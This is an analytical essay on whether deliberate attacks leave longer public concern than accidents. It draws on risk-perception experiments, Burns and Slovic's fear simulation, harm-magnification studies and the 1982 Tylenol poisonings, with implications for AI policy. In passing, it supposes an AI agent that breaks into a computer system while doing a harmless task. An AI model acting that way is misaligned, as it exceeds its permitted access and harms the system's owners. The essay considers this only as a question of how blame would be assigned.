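# Deliberate attacks and accidents as causes of lasting concern about a risk

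## What lasting concern is and how it is measured

Researchers in risk perception and public policy have long tried to explain why some harmful events change laws and habits for decades while others, often deadlier, lose public attention within weeks. One possible explanation is that people stay worried longer after deliberate harm than after accidental harm, and that governments go further in response. It is also unclear whether people's worry centers on the person who did the harm or on the thing that person used.

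The painkiller acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, allows a comparison between a deliberate attack and accidents. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago. Seven people died, and American drug makers have sold such medicines in tamper-resistant packaging ever since. ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* reports a federal count of 1,567 Americans killed by accidental acetaminophen overdoses from 2001 through 2010. An expert panel told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, in 1977 that a label warning about severe liver damage was "obligatory", but the FDA did not add it until 2009.

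Intent may not explain the whole difference. The overdose deaths happened one at a time, over years. McNeil, which makes Tylenol, fought the liver warning but had good commercial reasons to want a sealed bottle. People also retell the story of the 1982 poisonings partly because they led to change, and poisonings that changed nothing don't become business-school cases.

Criminals and governments already use AI systems in attacks, and AI systems have also caused damage that no one asked for. After a serious attack using AI, people might fear AI itself or only the attackers. Anyone who expects a disaster to lead to strict AI rules is assuming that people will fear AI itself.

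### Three measures that can move apart

Lasting concern is concern that researchers can still measure a year or more after the event. They use polls to measure personal worry and where the risk ranks among the country's problems. For personal worry, Gallup's *Attack on America* asks people how much they worry that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism. For rank, Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. The third measure is institutional change, which researchers look for in laws, agencies and budgets.

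In June 2009, nearly eight years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, three measures of Americans' concern about terrorism gave very different results. Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009) reported that 36% were very or somewhat worried about becoming victims, down from 59% in October 2001. Only 1% named terrorism as the top problem, down from a peak of 46%, yet 83% thought the country still needed the post-9/11 security measures. Concern would therefore have seemed to vanish if a researcher looked only at the top-problem ranking, but hardly to have faded if they looked only at support for security measures. Personal worry was between these extremes, far below its peak but still above the 24% of April 2000, the last reading before the attacks in the trend tables of Gallup's *Terrorism*.

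Such gaps have ordinary causes. The United States was in a recession that June. Because rank is relative, concern about the economy during a recession pushes other answers down even if nobody has become less afraid. An agency with staff and a budget also tends to outlast the alarm of its first years.

Worry can also persist without much institutional change. In September 2019, Gallup found that 46% of American adults worried about falling victim to terrorism and 45% about a mass shooting. The attacks of 2001 had changed aviation security worldwide, but school shootings get a lot of political attention and seldom change policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, attribute this to conflict over a divisive issue, in which rival advocates offer so many competing accounts of the problem and its solution that they crowd each other out.

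Poll results also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared two long-running questions about terrorism. The share of people who were personally worried fell to around 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there, while in late 2013 over 70% still thought another attack with a large loss of American life was likely. These answers are consistent, because a person can think an attack likely and still expect it to happen to someone else. Counting new laws can also mislead. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many post-disaster laws merely send more money to existing programmes, without anyone asking whether those programmes work.

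### The object of concern

The object of concern is whatever people hold responsible or fear after an event. If a criminal gang used a chatbot to write malicious software and shut down a hospital's computers, the five candidates would be the attacker (the gang), the tool (chatbots in general), its maker (the company that built this chatbot), the victim organisation (the hospital, for its poor defences) and the government (for letting the attack happen).

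The object of concern affects the response. Concern about the gang leads to arrests and sanctions. Concern about chatbots leads to tool control, which means restricting the weapon, material or technology rather than punishing whoever used it. If people blame the developer, they will want lawsuits or compulsory testing, and if they blame the hospital, they will want security standards for hospitals. Concern could therefore last for decades without leading to restrictions on the technology.

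Writers on AI policy have tended to decide what the concern is about by how they sort the risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the usual division into misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system, and accidents, where the system behaves in ways nobody intended. They argue that talk of misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives, incentives and access, while talk of accidents directs it to an engineer's patience, competence and caution. Both cover only the last step in what may be a long chain of causes. But limiting access to a capable AI system is a form of tool control as well as a response to malicious people, so fear of attackers can also lead to controls on the tool.

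### Signal value and social amplification

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that some events alarm people much more than others partly because of their signal value, the extent to which people take an event as a sign that more or worse harm of the same kind is coming. A train wreck can kill many people yet cause little lasting disturbance, because people understand trains and learn nothing new from the wreck. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that the experts do not understand or control the danger.

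Accidents can have signal value as well as attacks. Intent can raise signal value, since someone who has killed on purpose may do it again and others may copy the method. But intent can also lower signal value. If the police catch a lone poisoner with a private grudge, the public may reasonably decide that the danger has passed, whereas they have no such reassurance after a reactor fault that engineers cannot explain.

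A year later Slovic, the geographer Roger Kasperson and six others built signal value into a larger framework. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), they tried to explain why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes produce massive public reactions. They took their central metaphor of amplification from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens or weakens a signal on its way to the receiver.

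The process has two stages. In the first, information about the event passes through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, news media, activist groups, friends and colleagues. People at each station select some of the information, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on an altered version. A large volume of coverage can heighten alarm whether or not it is accurate. So can open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation, and words or images with strong associations, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy.

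In the second stage, people decide what the news means and what to do about it. Kasperson and colleagues proposed four pathways for this stage. Individuals use mental shortcuts and their own values to simplify a complicated risk. Political and social groups take up the issue and harden their positions. People weigh the event's signal value. A place or technology may also acquire a stigma, and people start to avoid it.

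These reactions also have effects, such as lost sales, stricter regulation, higher insurance costs or distrust of other technologies. Other people notice those effects and react in turn, which spreads the consequences further. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had larger effects. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter rules and stronger public opposition for the whole nuclear industry.

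The same process can reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, serious and well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest. Acetaminophen overdoses appear to be another example.

The framework describes reactions better than it predicts them. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks would set off which controversies. Another gap is that they built it around accidents. Their definition of a risk event covers releases, accidents and discoveries of pollution. They treat deliberate harm mainly as a result of heightened concern, listing sabotage and terrorism among the things it can provoke.

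Their framework still allows intent to matter. They observe that the indirect costs of an event often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether institutions seemed competent, whether the process seemed fair, and whether people can blame one of the major participants. A deliberate attack makes blame easy, but the framework does not specify whether easy blame prolongs concern or ends it.

Political scientists study how events draw government attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for, among other things, a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events that are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, that affect a definable place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls them "potential"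 focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will attract. He looks for effects over the following two years and warns that there may be none. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to DeLeo and colleagues, single events usually have less effect than that, and change tends to come after experience of similar events has accumulated. This concept, too, grew largely out of the study of unintended harm. Birkland based *After Disaster* on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

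### Between attack and accident

Many events fall between a deliberate attack and an accident, most commonly cases of negligence. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They chose to take that risk, though none of them wanted anyone to die.

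People can call an event an accident and still blame someone for it. In a forum debate under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Another participant placed negligent harm from AI between accident and misuse.

Sabotage is closer to a deliberate attack, though a worker who wrecks a machine may want to stop production and never imagine that anyone will get hurt. Insider crime is fully deliberate, but the attacker belongs to the organisation under attack, and people can fairly ask why it hired and trusted that person. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system while working on a harmless task is even harder to classify, because no person intended the intrusion but the agent took purposeful steps to achieve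 it.

The cause of some events is disputed, often because somebody has an interest in the answer. When McNeil opposed the liver warning in 1977, it told the FDA that people who overdosed on acetaminophen were "almost invariably" trying to kill themselves. If that had been true, the label would have mattered little, because the danger would have come from the patients' intentions. But in the federal data for 2010, 166 of the 321 acetaminophen deaths were accidental, and the rest were either deliberate or of unclear intent.

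### Differences that can pass for an effect of intent

Real attacks and real accidents differ in ways other than their cause, and these confounders could explain any difference in the concern they leave behind. If an attack that killed thousands leaves more concern than an accident that killed ten, the death toll may be the reason. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the events. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, describes imagined disasters at a theme park in which the number of deaths was 0, 15 or 495, and the cause was terrorism, another intentional act or something unintended. Researchers can't control the death toll in real events, although Three Mile Island shows that concern is only loosely related to the number of deaths.

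Novelty also gives an event high signal value, whether or not anyone intended the event. Many famous attacks were the first of their kind, and a serious attack with AI might well be too. If so, some of the alarm would come from the newness of AI and have little to do with malice.

The last two confounders are whether the culprit is still at large and whether the harm can be repeated. Both probably mattered after the Tylenol murders of 1982, because the police never charged anyone with the killings and any shopper could see how easily someone might do the same again. But both are also part of how intent affects concern. Only deliberate harm has a culprit who can escape, and an attacker, unlike a burst pipe, can choose to strike again. A researcher who held both constant might therefore remove much of the effect under study.

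The nearest accidental equivalent to an uncaught attacker is a fault that nobody has found in a product still in use. If people stay worried after attacks mainly because the attacker might return, an unexplained fault in an AI system that millions use every day should worry them for about as long as an uncaught poisoner would. If malice itself prolongs worry, the poisoner should worry them for longer.

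## Experiments that keep the harm the same and change the intent

People in these experiments only read about an invented disaster, and they usually answer within minutes. Researchers can learn a good deal this way about how intent affects first reactions, but much less about whether that effect lasts a year.

### Terrorism, crime and accident at a theme park

The risk researcher William Burns carried out the theme-park survey with Slovic. They wrote sixteen versions of the disaster and randomly assigned students at a university in San Diego County to read them. Besides the cause and the number of casualties, they varied whether an explosion or an infectious disease did the damage and whether the victims were tourists or government officials. Some of the accidents involved negligence. The terrorists wanted either to free prisoners or just to spread fear, and in some versions they killed themselves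 in the attack.

The students' answers about risk and about their own likely behaviour depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it was a blast or a disease. Suicide, negligence, motive and the victims' identity mattered less. The number of casualties hardly mattered once Burns and Slovic had controlled for the other factors. That agrees with Slovic's older argument about signal value. Another possible explanation is that someone who reads about 15 casualties, with no other disaster for comparison, has little idea whether 15 is a lot.

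In this survey, some of the non-terrorist versions described deliberate crimes, yet motive mattered less than whether the event was terrorism. So the students seem to have reacted to something beyond the intent to harm. Perhaps they assumed that terrorists have accomplices and further plans, which a criminal with a private grudge may not have. If so, "attacks worry people more than accidents" is too broad a reading of the result, and a ransom-seeking gang might alarm people less than a terrorist cell that did the same damage.

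### What keeps a simulated city afraid

The survey measured fear only once, so it could not show how long the fear would last. Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, therefore used the answers to build a simulation of a city of one million adults. An event at the park endangers 1,000 people and kills 500 of them, whether the cause is an anthrax release, a bomb or the accidental explosion of a propane tank. The simulation tracks how many residents are unconcerned, concerned or fearful each day for the next six months.

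Burns and Slovic gave each event two main characteristics. The first is its risk signal, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the event indicates present or future danger, much like signal value. The second is the length of the investigation, which is roughly the time before anyone can tell the public something definite about causes and consequences.

| Event | Risk signal | Length of investigation | Residents still fearful after two months |
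|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax release | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Propane tank accident | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

The deaths and the risk signal set off an investigation, which leads to television coverage that makes residents aware of the event. They judge the danger largely by how intense the investigation looks, and some become concerned and then fearful.

Several of these steps feed back on earlier ones. Concerned people talk to others and worry them, and at the height of a crisis each resident might talk to ten people a day. Widespread fear also prompts more investigation and more coverage, which frighten more people. Other loops limit concern. People run out of unworried friends to tell, television coverage shifts to other stories, and social services, religious groups and other local networks calm people who are afraid.

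Residents' sense of danger rises much faster than it falls. They adjust within hours when the investigation looks much more serious than they had assumed, but need about a week when it looks much less serious. The downward adjustment takes even longer once the news has faded, because Burns and Slovic assume that people revise their view only to the extent that they are aware of the event. After the anthrax release, more than 85% of residents are fearful within days. Two months later, television coverage has fallen below 5% of its peak, but the investigation still takes up 52% of the available resources and 44% of residents are still afraid.

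At first, both attacks frighten many more people than the accident does, and fear peaks at about the same level for each attack. After two months, though, the bomb and the accident are only four percentage points apart, while the two attacks are twenty points apart. Burns and Slovic attribute the gap between anthrax and the bomb largely to the longer investigation. On these figures, fear peaks higher after an attack than after an accident, but how long it lasts depends more on how soon someone can explain what happened than on whether it was deliberate.

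Lasting fear also depends on how soon help arrives. The figures in the table assume that local groups take three days on average to respond. If they take one day, 20% of residents are still fearful two months after the anthrax release, the same share as after the propane accident. If they take five days, 62% are. Quicker reassurance can therefore remove the whole difference in lasting fear between a biological attack and an accident, at least in this imaginary city.

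Much of this follows directly from what Burns and Slovic put into the model. They calculated each day's new investigative effort as

(0.1 × casualties + 0.85 × risk signal + 0.05 × fear) × (unused resources ÷ delay),

where casualties and fear both run from 0 to 1. Casualties reach 1 at a hundred deaths, so the other four hundred add nothing. Leaving fear aside, the first bracket comes to 0.95 for the anthrax release, 0.78 for the bomb and 0.355 for the propane accident. An anthrax release that killed nobody would still score 0.85, more than twice as much as an accident that killed 500. Burns and Slovic wanted to allow for that possibility, and their survey gave them some reason to. But nobody can then treat the weak effect of deaths in the simulation as a discovery.

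The same applies to the effect of a long investigation. In the model, the anthrax investigation loses a sixtieth of its intensity each day, and the propane investigation a tenth. Since residents judge the danger by the investigation, a long one will almost inevitably produce long-lasting fear. Burns and Slovic chose the investigation lengths themselves, judging that anthrax would need at least 60 days. They based the risk signals on the survey and on conversations with emergency workers, and acknowledged that many other relationships in the model rested on "reasonable but subjective judgments".

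One of those choices was Burns and Slovic's assumption that local groups would try to reduce the number of fearful people to 10% of the population, because a lower target might be unrealistic. Fearful residents in the simulation have no other way of calming down, so any event that frightens more than a tenth of the city leaves a tenth of it permanently afraid. The simulation illustrates how fear could persist, but it can't measure whether real fear does.

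Burns and Slovic compared one of their results, a figure of 44%, with a national survey taken two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that survey, 21% of people described themselves as very afraid and 23% as somewhat afraid, which also totals 44%. Burns and Slovic found the match encouraging but warned that the two studies may not measure fear in the same way. The survey also covered a whole country after almost 3,000 deaths, while their study covered one city after 500, so the agreement may be partly luck.

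Burns and Slovic did not report the most useful run, which would have been either a propane explosion that took 60 days to explain or an anthrax release that the police solved in ten. Judging by their equations, a mysterious accident would keep people afraid for longer than the ordinary one did, which fits the idea that an unexplained fault and an uncaught poisoner cause worry in a similar way.

In the Cato Unbound essay *The Path Well Taken*, Burns nevertheless argued that terrorism differs from other disasters because there is malevolence behind it and because there is no moment when someone can sound the "all clear". Burns wrote that alarm "persists much longer than in other types of disasters". The second reason is persuasive, but it also applies to other harms, such as a contaminated valley.

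*Public Response*, a set of slides by Burns (2009), points in the same direction. It compares the half-lives of several reactions, meaning the time each took to shrink by half. The half-life was 60 days for fear in the anthrax simulation, 45 days for the drop in train travel after the London bombings of 2005, and about 90 days for the drop in American domestic air travel after September 2001. The financial crisis of 2008, which was not an attack, had a half-life of 65 days, measured by an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing.

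These are very different measures, and people may avoid trains because of delays and closures as well as fear. Still, the half-life for the crisis that nobody intended falls between those for the two real attacks. All of the half-lives are short. If a reaction kept halving every 60 days, less than 2% of it would remain after a year, and at 90 days about 6% would. Worry about terrorism after 2001 lasted much longer than that in the national polls, so the fear that drove people off trains and aeroplanes in the first weeks probably did not sustain it.

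### A dirty bomb and an earthquake

In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, Burns also tested what people would avoid after an attack. A nationwide panel read about two disasters. In one, a dirty bomb, which mixes ordinary explosives with radioactive material, killed 180 people in the financial district of Los Angeles. In the other, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake killed 195 people near the city. In both cases, the authorities declared the area safe after 30 days, though rebuilding after the earthquake would take many more months.

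The dirty bomb caused much more concern, despite its slightly lower death toll and lighter property damage. People were more reluctant to visit Los Angeles or do business with it. They were especially wary of products that might carry contamination and of nonessential services that would take them near the affected area.

Burns and the other researchers then put the answers into a model of the Los Angeles economy. They estimated that for every dollar of output lost through deaths, injuries and interrupted business, about 15 more would be lost because customers would buy less, workers would want higher pay to come to the area, and investors would demand higher returns. The figure is probably sensitive to its assumptions. In the 2009 slides, Burns had reported a preliminary increase of only 155% from such indirect effects for a similar set of Los Angeles disasters.

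The two events differed in the type of hazard as well as in intent. One involved radiation, which people can't see and which may linger, and the other was a natural hazard that Californians know well. The reluctance to buy products that might be contaminated suggests that the radiation caused much of the reaction. The proper comparison would be an accidental release of the same material, perhaps from a lorry crash, with the same deaths and clean-up. Without that comparison, the experiment is better evidence that people fear contamination than that they fear malice. It also shows how concern can extend to a material, since someone who avoids Los Angeles produce after the clean-up is worried about more than the bombers.

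### The same damage, judged larger

Burns and Slovic studied how much danger people expected. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, both then at Princeton University, studied whether people judge past damage to be greater when someone caused it on purpose. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), they reported this tendency, which they call harm magnification, across a series of studies, in both personal ratings of harm and estimates of money lost.

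In one study, 80 participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut the employees' pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that the executive had chosen a bad investment on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The pay cut was the same in both versions. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, participants who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

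Those participants may reasonably have judged the harm to be greater, since employees whose boss has cheated them have lost some trust as well as some pay. Ames and Fiske therefore set a task with a correct answer. They had 55 people read about a town that was short of water, look briefly at a list of the resulting losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimate the total, which was $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 among those who thought nobody had intended the shortage, and $5,120, or 79% too high, among those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose.

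The error remained when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy, and when they provided a separate space for punitive damages so that participants could punish the man without inflating their estimate of the losses. These results make it less likely that people were knowingly using the estimate to express disapproval.

Published accounts differ on the cause of the harm in the unintended version of the river story. *Intent to Harm*, a summary from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, attributes it to a drought, and the blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) to a lack of rain. In Scientific American, a man diverts the river by accident. If the cause was drought, Ames and Fiske were comparing a person with the weather, and a careless engineer might also have raised the estimates. The story about the chief executive avoids this problem because the same person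 made the same bad investment in both versions.

Ames and Fiske think that people exaggerate the damage because they want to blame someone. In the studies where they measured this wish to blame, it statistically accounted for the whole effect of intent. Two years later, they tested the idea more directly in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015). They borrowed methods from animal research, in which scientists infer what an animal wants from what it chooses and how hard it works. People who had read about intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. In a further experiment, Ames and Fiske measured how hard, how fast and how long people worked at blaming.

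Scientific American also describes experiments by a group at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Participants credited the patient with more mental life when the nurse had done it on purpose than when she had done it by accident. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and white participants rated the harm done by an act of cultural borrowing. Their average rating was 4.49 when the borrower had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the borrower meant well. Good intentions therefore lowered the perceived harm, whereas participants in the river study judged unintended losses about correctly. But insult may be part of the harm of cultural appropriation, so participants could be right to consider intent in their ratings. None of these experiments repeats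 the arithmetic test, which is the most striking part of the case.

The true effect may be smaller than the first estimates. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 social science experiments published between 2015 and 2018 in *PNAS*, which also published the 2015 paper. Only 54% of the results replicated, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. That average is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked most of the 26 from the experiments that forecasters thought most or least likely to replicate. The original experiments averaged 292 participants, far more than the 55 who read about the river. If the difference of about $2,400 between the two river groups shrank in the same proportion, it would still be about $1,100, a large error in adding up a list.

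Ames and Fiske suggest that harm magnification may help explain why governments spend so much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition or global warming. That is plausible, but the experiments did not ask participants to set budgets or test them again a year later. Participants also judged past losses, and a person can overestimate the harm an attacker did without thinking that another attack is likely. Harm magnification might strengthen the demand for a response without making the worry last longer.

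### Anger at the attacker and fear of the next attack

Deliberate harm makes people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions have opposite effects on how much danger they see. The psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested this in November 2001 on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They randomly assigned people to write about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the September attacks. News reports reinforced the emotion, such as one about bioterrorism for fear and one about people celebrating the attacks for anger.

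In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner and colleagues reported that fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. Even the angry group greatly overestimated the danger. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

A report about bioterrorism informs people as well as frightening them, so it might have raised their estimates of risk even if they had stayed calm. But Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at emotions people already felt. Lerner and Dacher Keltner had also found it before the attacks, in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Angry people made more optimistic estimates and riskier choices than fearful people, and were more like happy people than fearful ones. They traced the difference to certainty and control.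 Fear goes with not knowing what will happen and being unable to prevent it, while anger tends to go with being sure of what happened and feeling able to do something about it.

Angry people gave low estimates of risk, but ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry supported tougher policies than those who were mainly afraid. Someone can therefore want a severe response to an attack without expecting another, which helps explain how demands for action can outlast personal worry.

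Anger may also make people less concerned about the tool used in an attack. Fearful people want precautions, such as restrictions on a dangerous chemical, while angry people want the culprit punished and feel less need to guard against the chemical. Lerner and colleagues didn't ask about controls on weapons or materials, so anger's effect on concern about the tool is an inference. If it is right, that concern should be strongest while the attacker is unknown and weaken once the authorities name a culprit, because people then have someone to be angry at.

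### Where people stop looking for causes

People may also overlook the tool because of how they explain events. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people tend to trace a chain of causes back only as far as a free and deliberate human act. Suppose someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames until a forest burns down. Most people would say the smoker caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, most would say the stranger caused it, although the forest would have survived without the cigarette.

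On this account, the maker of a tool is like the smoker. People will trace a mechanical failure back to whoever designed or neglected the machine, but they are less inclined to trace a murder back to whoever supplied the weapon. Hart and Honoré did make an exception for people who give others the opportunity to do harm, such as someone whose job was to keep a thief out but who left the door unlocked. A manufacturer could therefore still share the blame if people thought it had a duty to prevent that particular misuse.

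People may prefer deliberate causes for sound statistical reasons. Someone who intends to burn down a forest will usually find a way, so the intention predicts the fire better than any one can of petrol does. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, examined whether statistical principles can explain why people prefer voluntary causes. If people are tracking probabilities, they should put more of the blame on a tool that makes attacks much easier. But if they settle on a deliberate act simply because it is deliberate, they may not blame the tool, however much it contributed.

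Americans' explanations of the September attacks fit the idea of a stopping point quite well. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006) sorted the causes that people in the November 2001 study mentioned when writing about their anger or sadness. The attackers made up 76% of the causes, the US government 7%, foreign leaders and countries 4%, and lax American security 4%. The remaining categories were religious conflict, God or Satan, and weak foreign relations. No category covered the aircraft, their builders or the airlines, although the hijackers had used airliners as weapons.

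Anger seemed to make people look harder for causes. Of those who wrote about anger, 73% named at least one cause, compared with 33% of those who wrote about sadness and 37% of those who wrote about fear. The anger group also named every kind of cause more often, including lax security. So anger didn't simply narrow attention to the attackers, which counts against a crude version of the argument that anger protects the tool.

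The questions probably produced some of this difference, because people asked what makes them most angry about a mass murder will naturally mention the murderers, while people asked what makes them sad will write about the dead. The two groups' feelings differed much less than their answers. On a scale from 0 to 8, anger averaged 5.4 among the people who wrote about anger and 4.8 among those who wrote about sadness. Small and colleagues also note that the media had given the attackers a great deal of attention. The 76% is therefore good evidence of whom people were angry with two months after the attacks, but not of what they would have blamed if asked how the attacks were possible.

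None of these experiments involved AI. If people stop tracing a cause once they reach a deliberate human act, most would blame a criminal who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning and give less thought to the company behind the chatbot. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing routine work, there would be no such act, and people should trace the cause back to the developer. They might instead regard the agent as having acted deliberately and stop there, in which case they would blame the developer less than they would for an ordinary software fault. Researchers could test this by describing the same damage to everyone, varying whether the user had asked for it, and having people divide the blame among the user, the developer and the AI system. They would need to ask the same people again a year later to find out whether any difference lasts.

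## The Tylenol poisonings of 1982

The Tylenol case provides a record of reactions over many years, which the experiments lack. The record includes consumer surveys, sales figures, share prices and a packaging rule that is still in force more than four decades later. The same company and regulator also dealt with accidental overdoses of the drug.

### From the first deaths to a packaging rule

On 29 September 1982, 12-year-old Mary Kellerman took Extra-Strength Tylenol for a cold and died within hours. Adam Janus, 27, who lived in another Chicago suburb, took two capsules the same day and also died. His brother and sister-in-law, who had headaches from grief, took capsules from a bottle in his house and died too. Three other women also died, bringing the total to seven, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves*.

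Investigators soon ruled out tampering at the factories. The FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, explained why in testimony that the Alaska State Legislature (1983) kept in its file on a tampering bill. The poisoned capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, yet all the deaths were around Chicago. The amount of cyanide varied from capsule to capsule. The first lots had reached the Chicago area in mid-August, but cyanide starts to break down a gelatin capsule after about a week, and these capsules were only beginning to deteriorate. Somebody had evidently bought or taken bottles from shops, put cyanide in some of the capsules and returned the bottles to the shelves.

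McNeil at first withdrew the affected lots and all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago. James Burke, the chairman of its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, wanted to go further. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol* that the FBI and the FDA both advised Burke against a hasty national recall. The FBI feared that a recall would show the poisoner he could force a major corporation to give in, and the FDA feared that it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On 5 October, after strychnine turned up in a bottle in California, Johnson & Johnson recalled all Tylenol capsules, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

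By mid-October the FDA had received over 150 reports of deaths or illnesses that might involve Tylenol. It could not link any later case to contaminated capsules. Its staff had tested more than 1.5 million capsules in four days and found only one bottle with cyanide besides those that had already killed people. But some people copied the crime, or tried to. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* gives an FDA count of more than 270 tampering incidents in the month after the deaths, including pills containing rat poison and Halloween sweets with pins in them. A frightened public is likely to report more false alarms as well as more real crimes, so the count is a better measure of public fear than of danger.

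Hayes told a House hearing on 15 October that tampering had previously been too "uncommon and sporadic" to justify industry-wide measures. The FDA was already drafting a rule, partly because local governments had started to act. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) notes that Cook County, which includes Chicago, had approved an ordinance requiring sealed containers. Hayes worried that conflicting local laws would make it impractical to sell medicines nationwide. On 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths, the FDA published a final rule and invited comments afterwards.

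### Why the FDA treated the package as the weak point

The rule covers most medicines sold without a prescription. Its current text, *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a package to have an indicator or barrier that visibly shows if someone has opened it, such as a plastic band around the neck of the bottle. The package must also be distinctive, because otherwise a poisoner could replace a broken seal with a similar one from a shop. A label must tell buyers which seal to look for, and the manufacturer must print it where it will survive if the seal is missing, because a buyer who has never seen the seal would not otherwise notice that it is gone.

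The package does not have to be hard to open. When health professionals' organisations and consumer groups worried that elderly people and people with weak or impaired hands would struggle with it, the FDA replied in the Federal Register (1983), the government's official journal, that even a fragile paper seal could be enough. It rejected a common type of cellulose band because many people knew how to remove and replace it without leaving a trace. The rule helps customers notice tampering but does little to stop a poisoner from opening the bottle.

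People could support such a rule without thinking McNeil guilty. The FDA conceded in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) that the 1982 package had met all its requirements at the time. But the agency already had authority to make manufacturers protect medicines against foreseeable causes of contamination, and after the Chicago deaths it counted deliberate poisoning among those causes. An unsealed bottle of painkillers can now be legally "adulterated" even if the pills are uncontaminated.

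The FDA left prescription drugs out of its packaging rule because they are kept behind the pharmacy counter, where shoppers can't reach them. The rule was meant to protect medicine in places where a stranger could tamper with it. It was a mild form of tool control because it restricted the unsealed bottles that the murderer had used to deliver the poison, though it did not restrict cyanide itself.

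Congress responded separately and more slowly, with the Federal Anti-Tampering Act of 13 October 1983, which made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* describes the Act as a response to the Chicago deaths. Stella Nickell was the first person convicted under it. She put cyanide in Excedrin, another painkiller, and killed her husband and a stranger, hoping to pass off her husband's death as random tampering and collect more insurance money.

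### An open threat and a second poisoning

The police never found the Chicago killer. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that a year after the murders, the state task force had checked 60,000 tips and shrunk from 150 agents to ten. James Lewis, who had demanded $1 million from Johnson & Johnson to "stop the killing", went to prison for extortion, but Retro Report notes that nobody built a case against him for the deaths. Even an arrest would not have removed the danger entirely, because anyone could copy the method.

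In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking Tylenol capsules containing cyanide. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling non-prescription capsules, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and urged customers to switch to "caplets", solid tablets shaped like capsules. The FDA did not ban other companies' capsules, but in 1989 it required two protective features on packages of two-piece capsules unless the manufacturer sealed each capsule.

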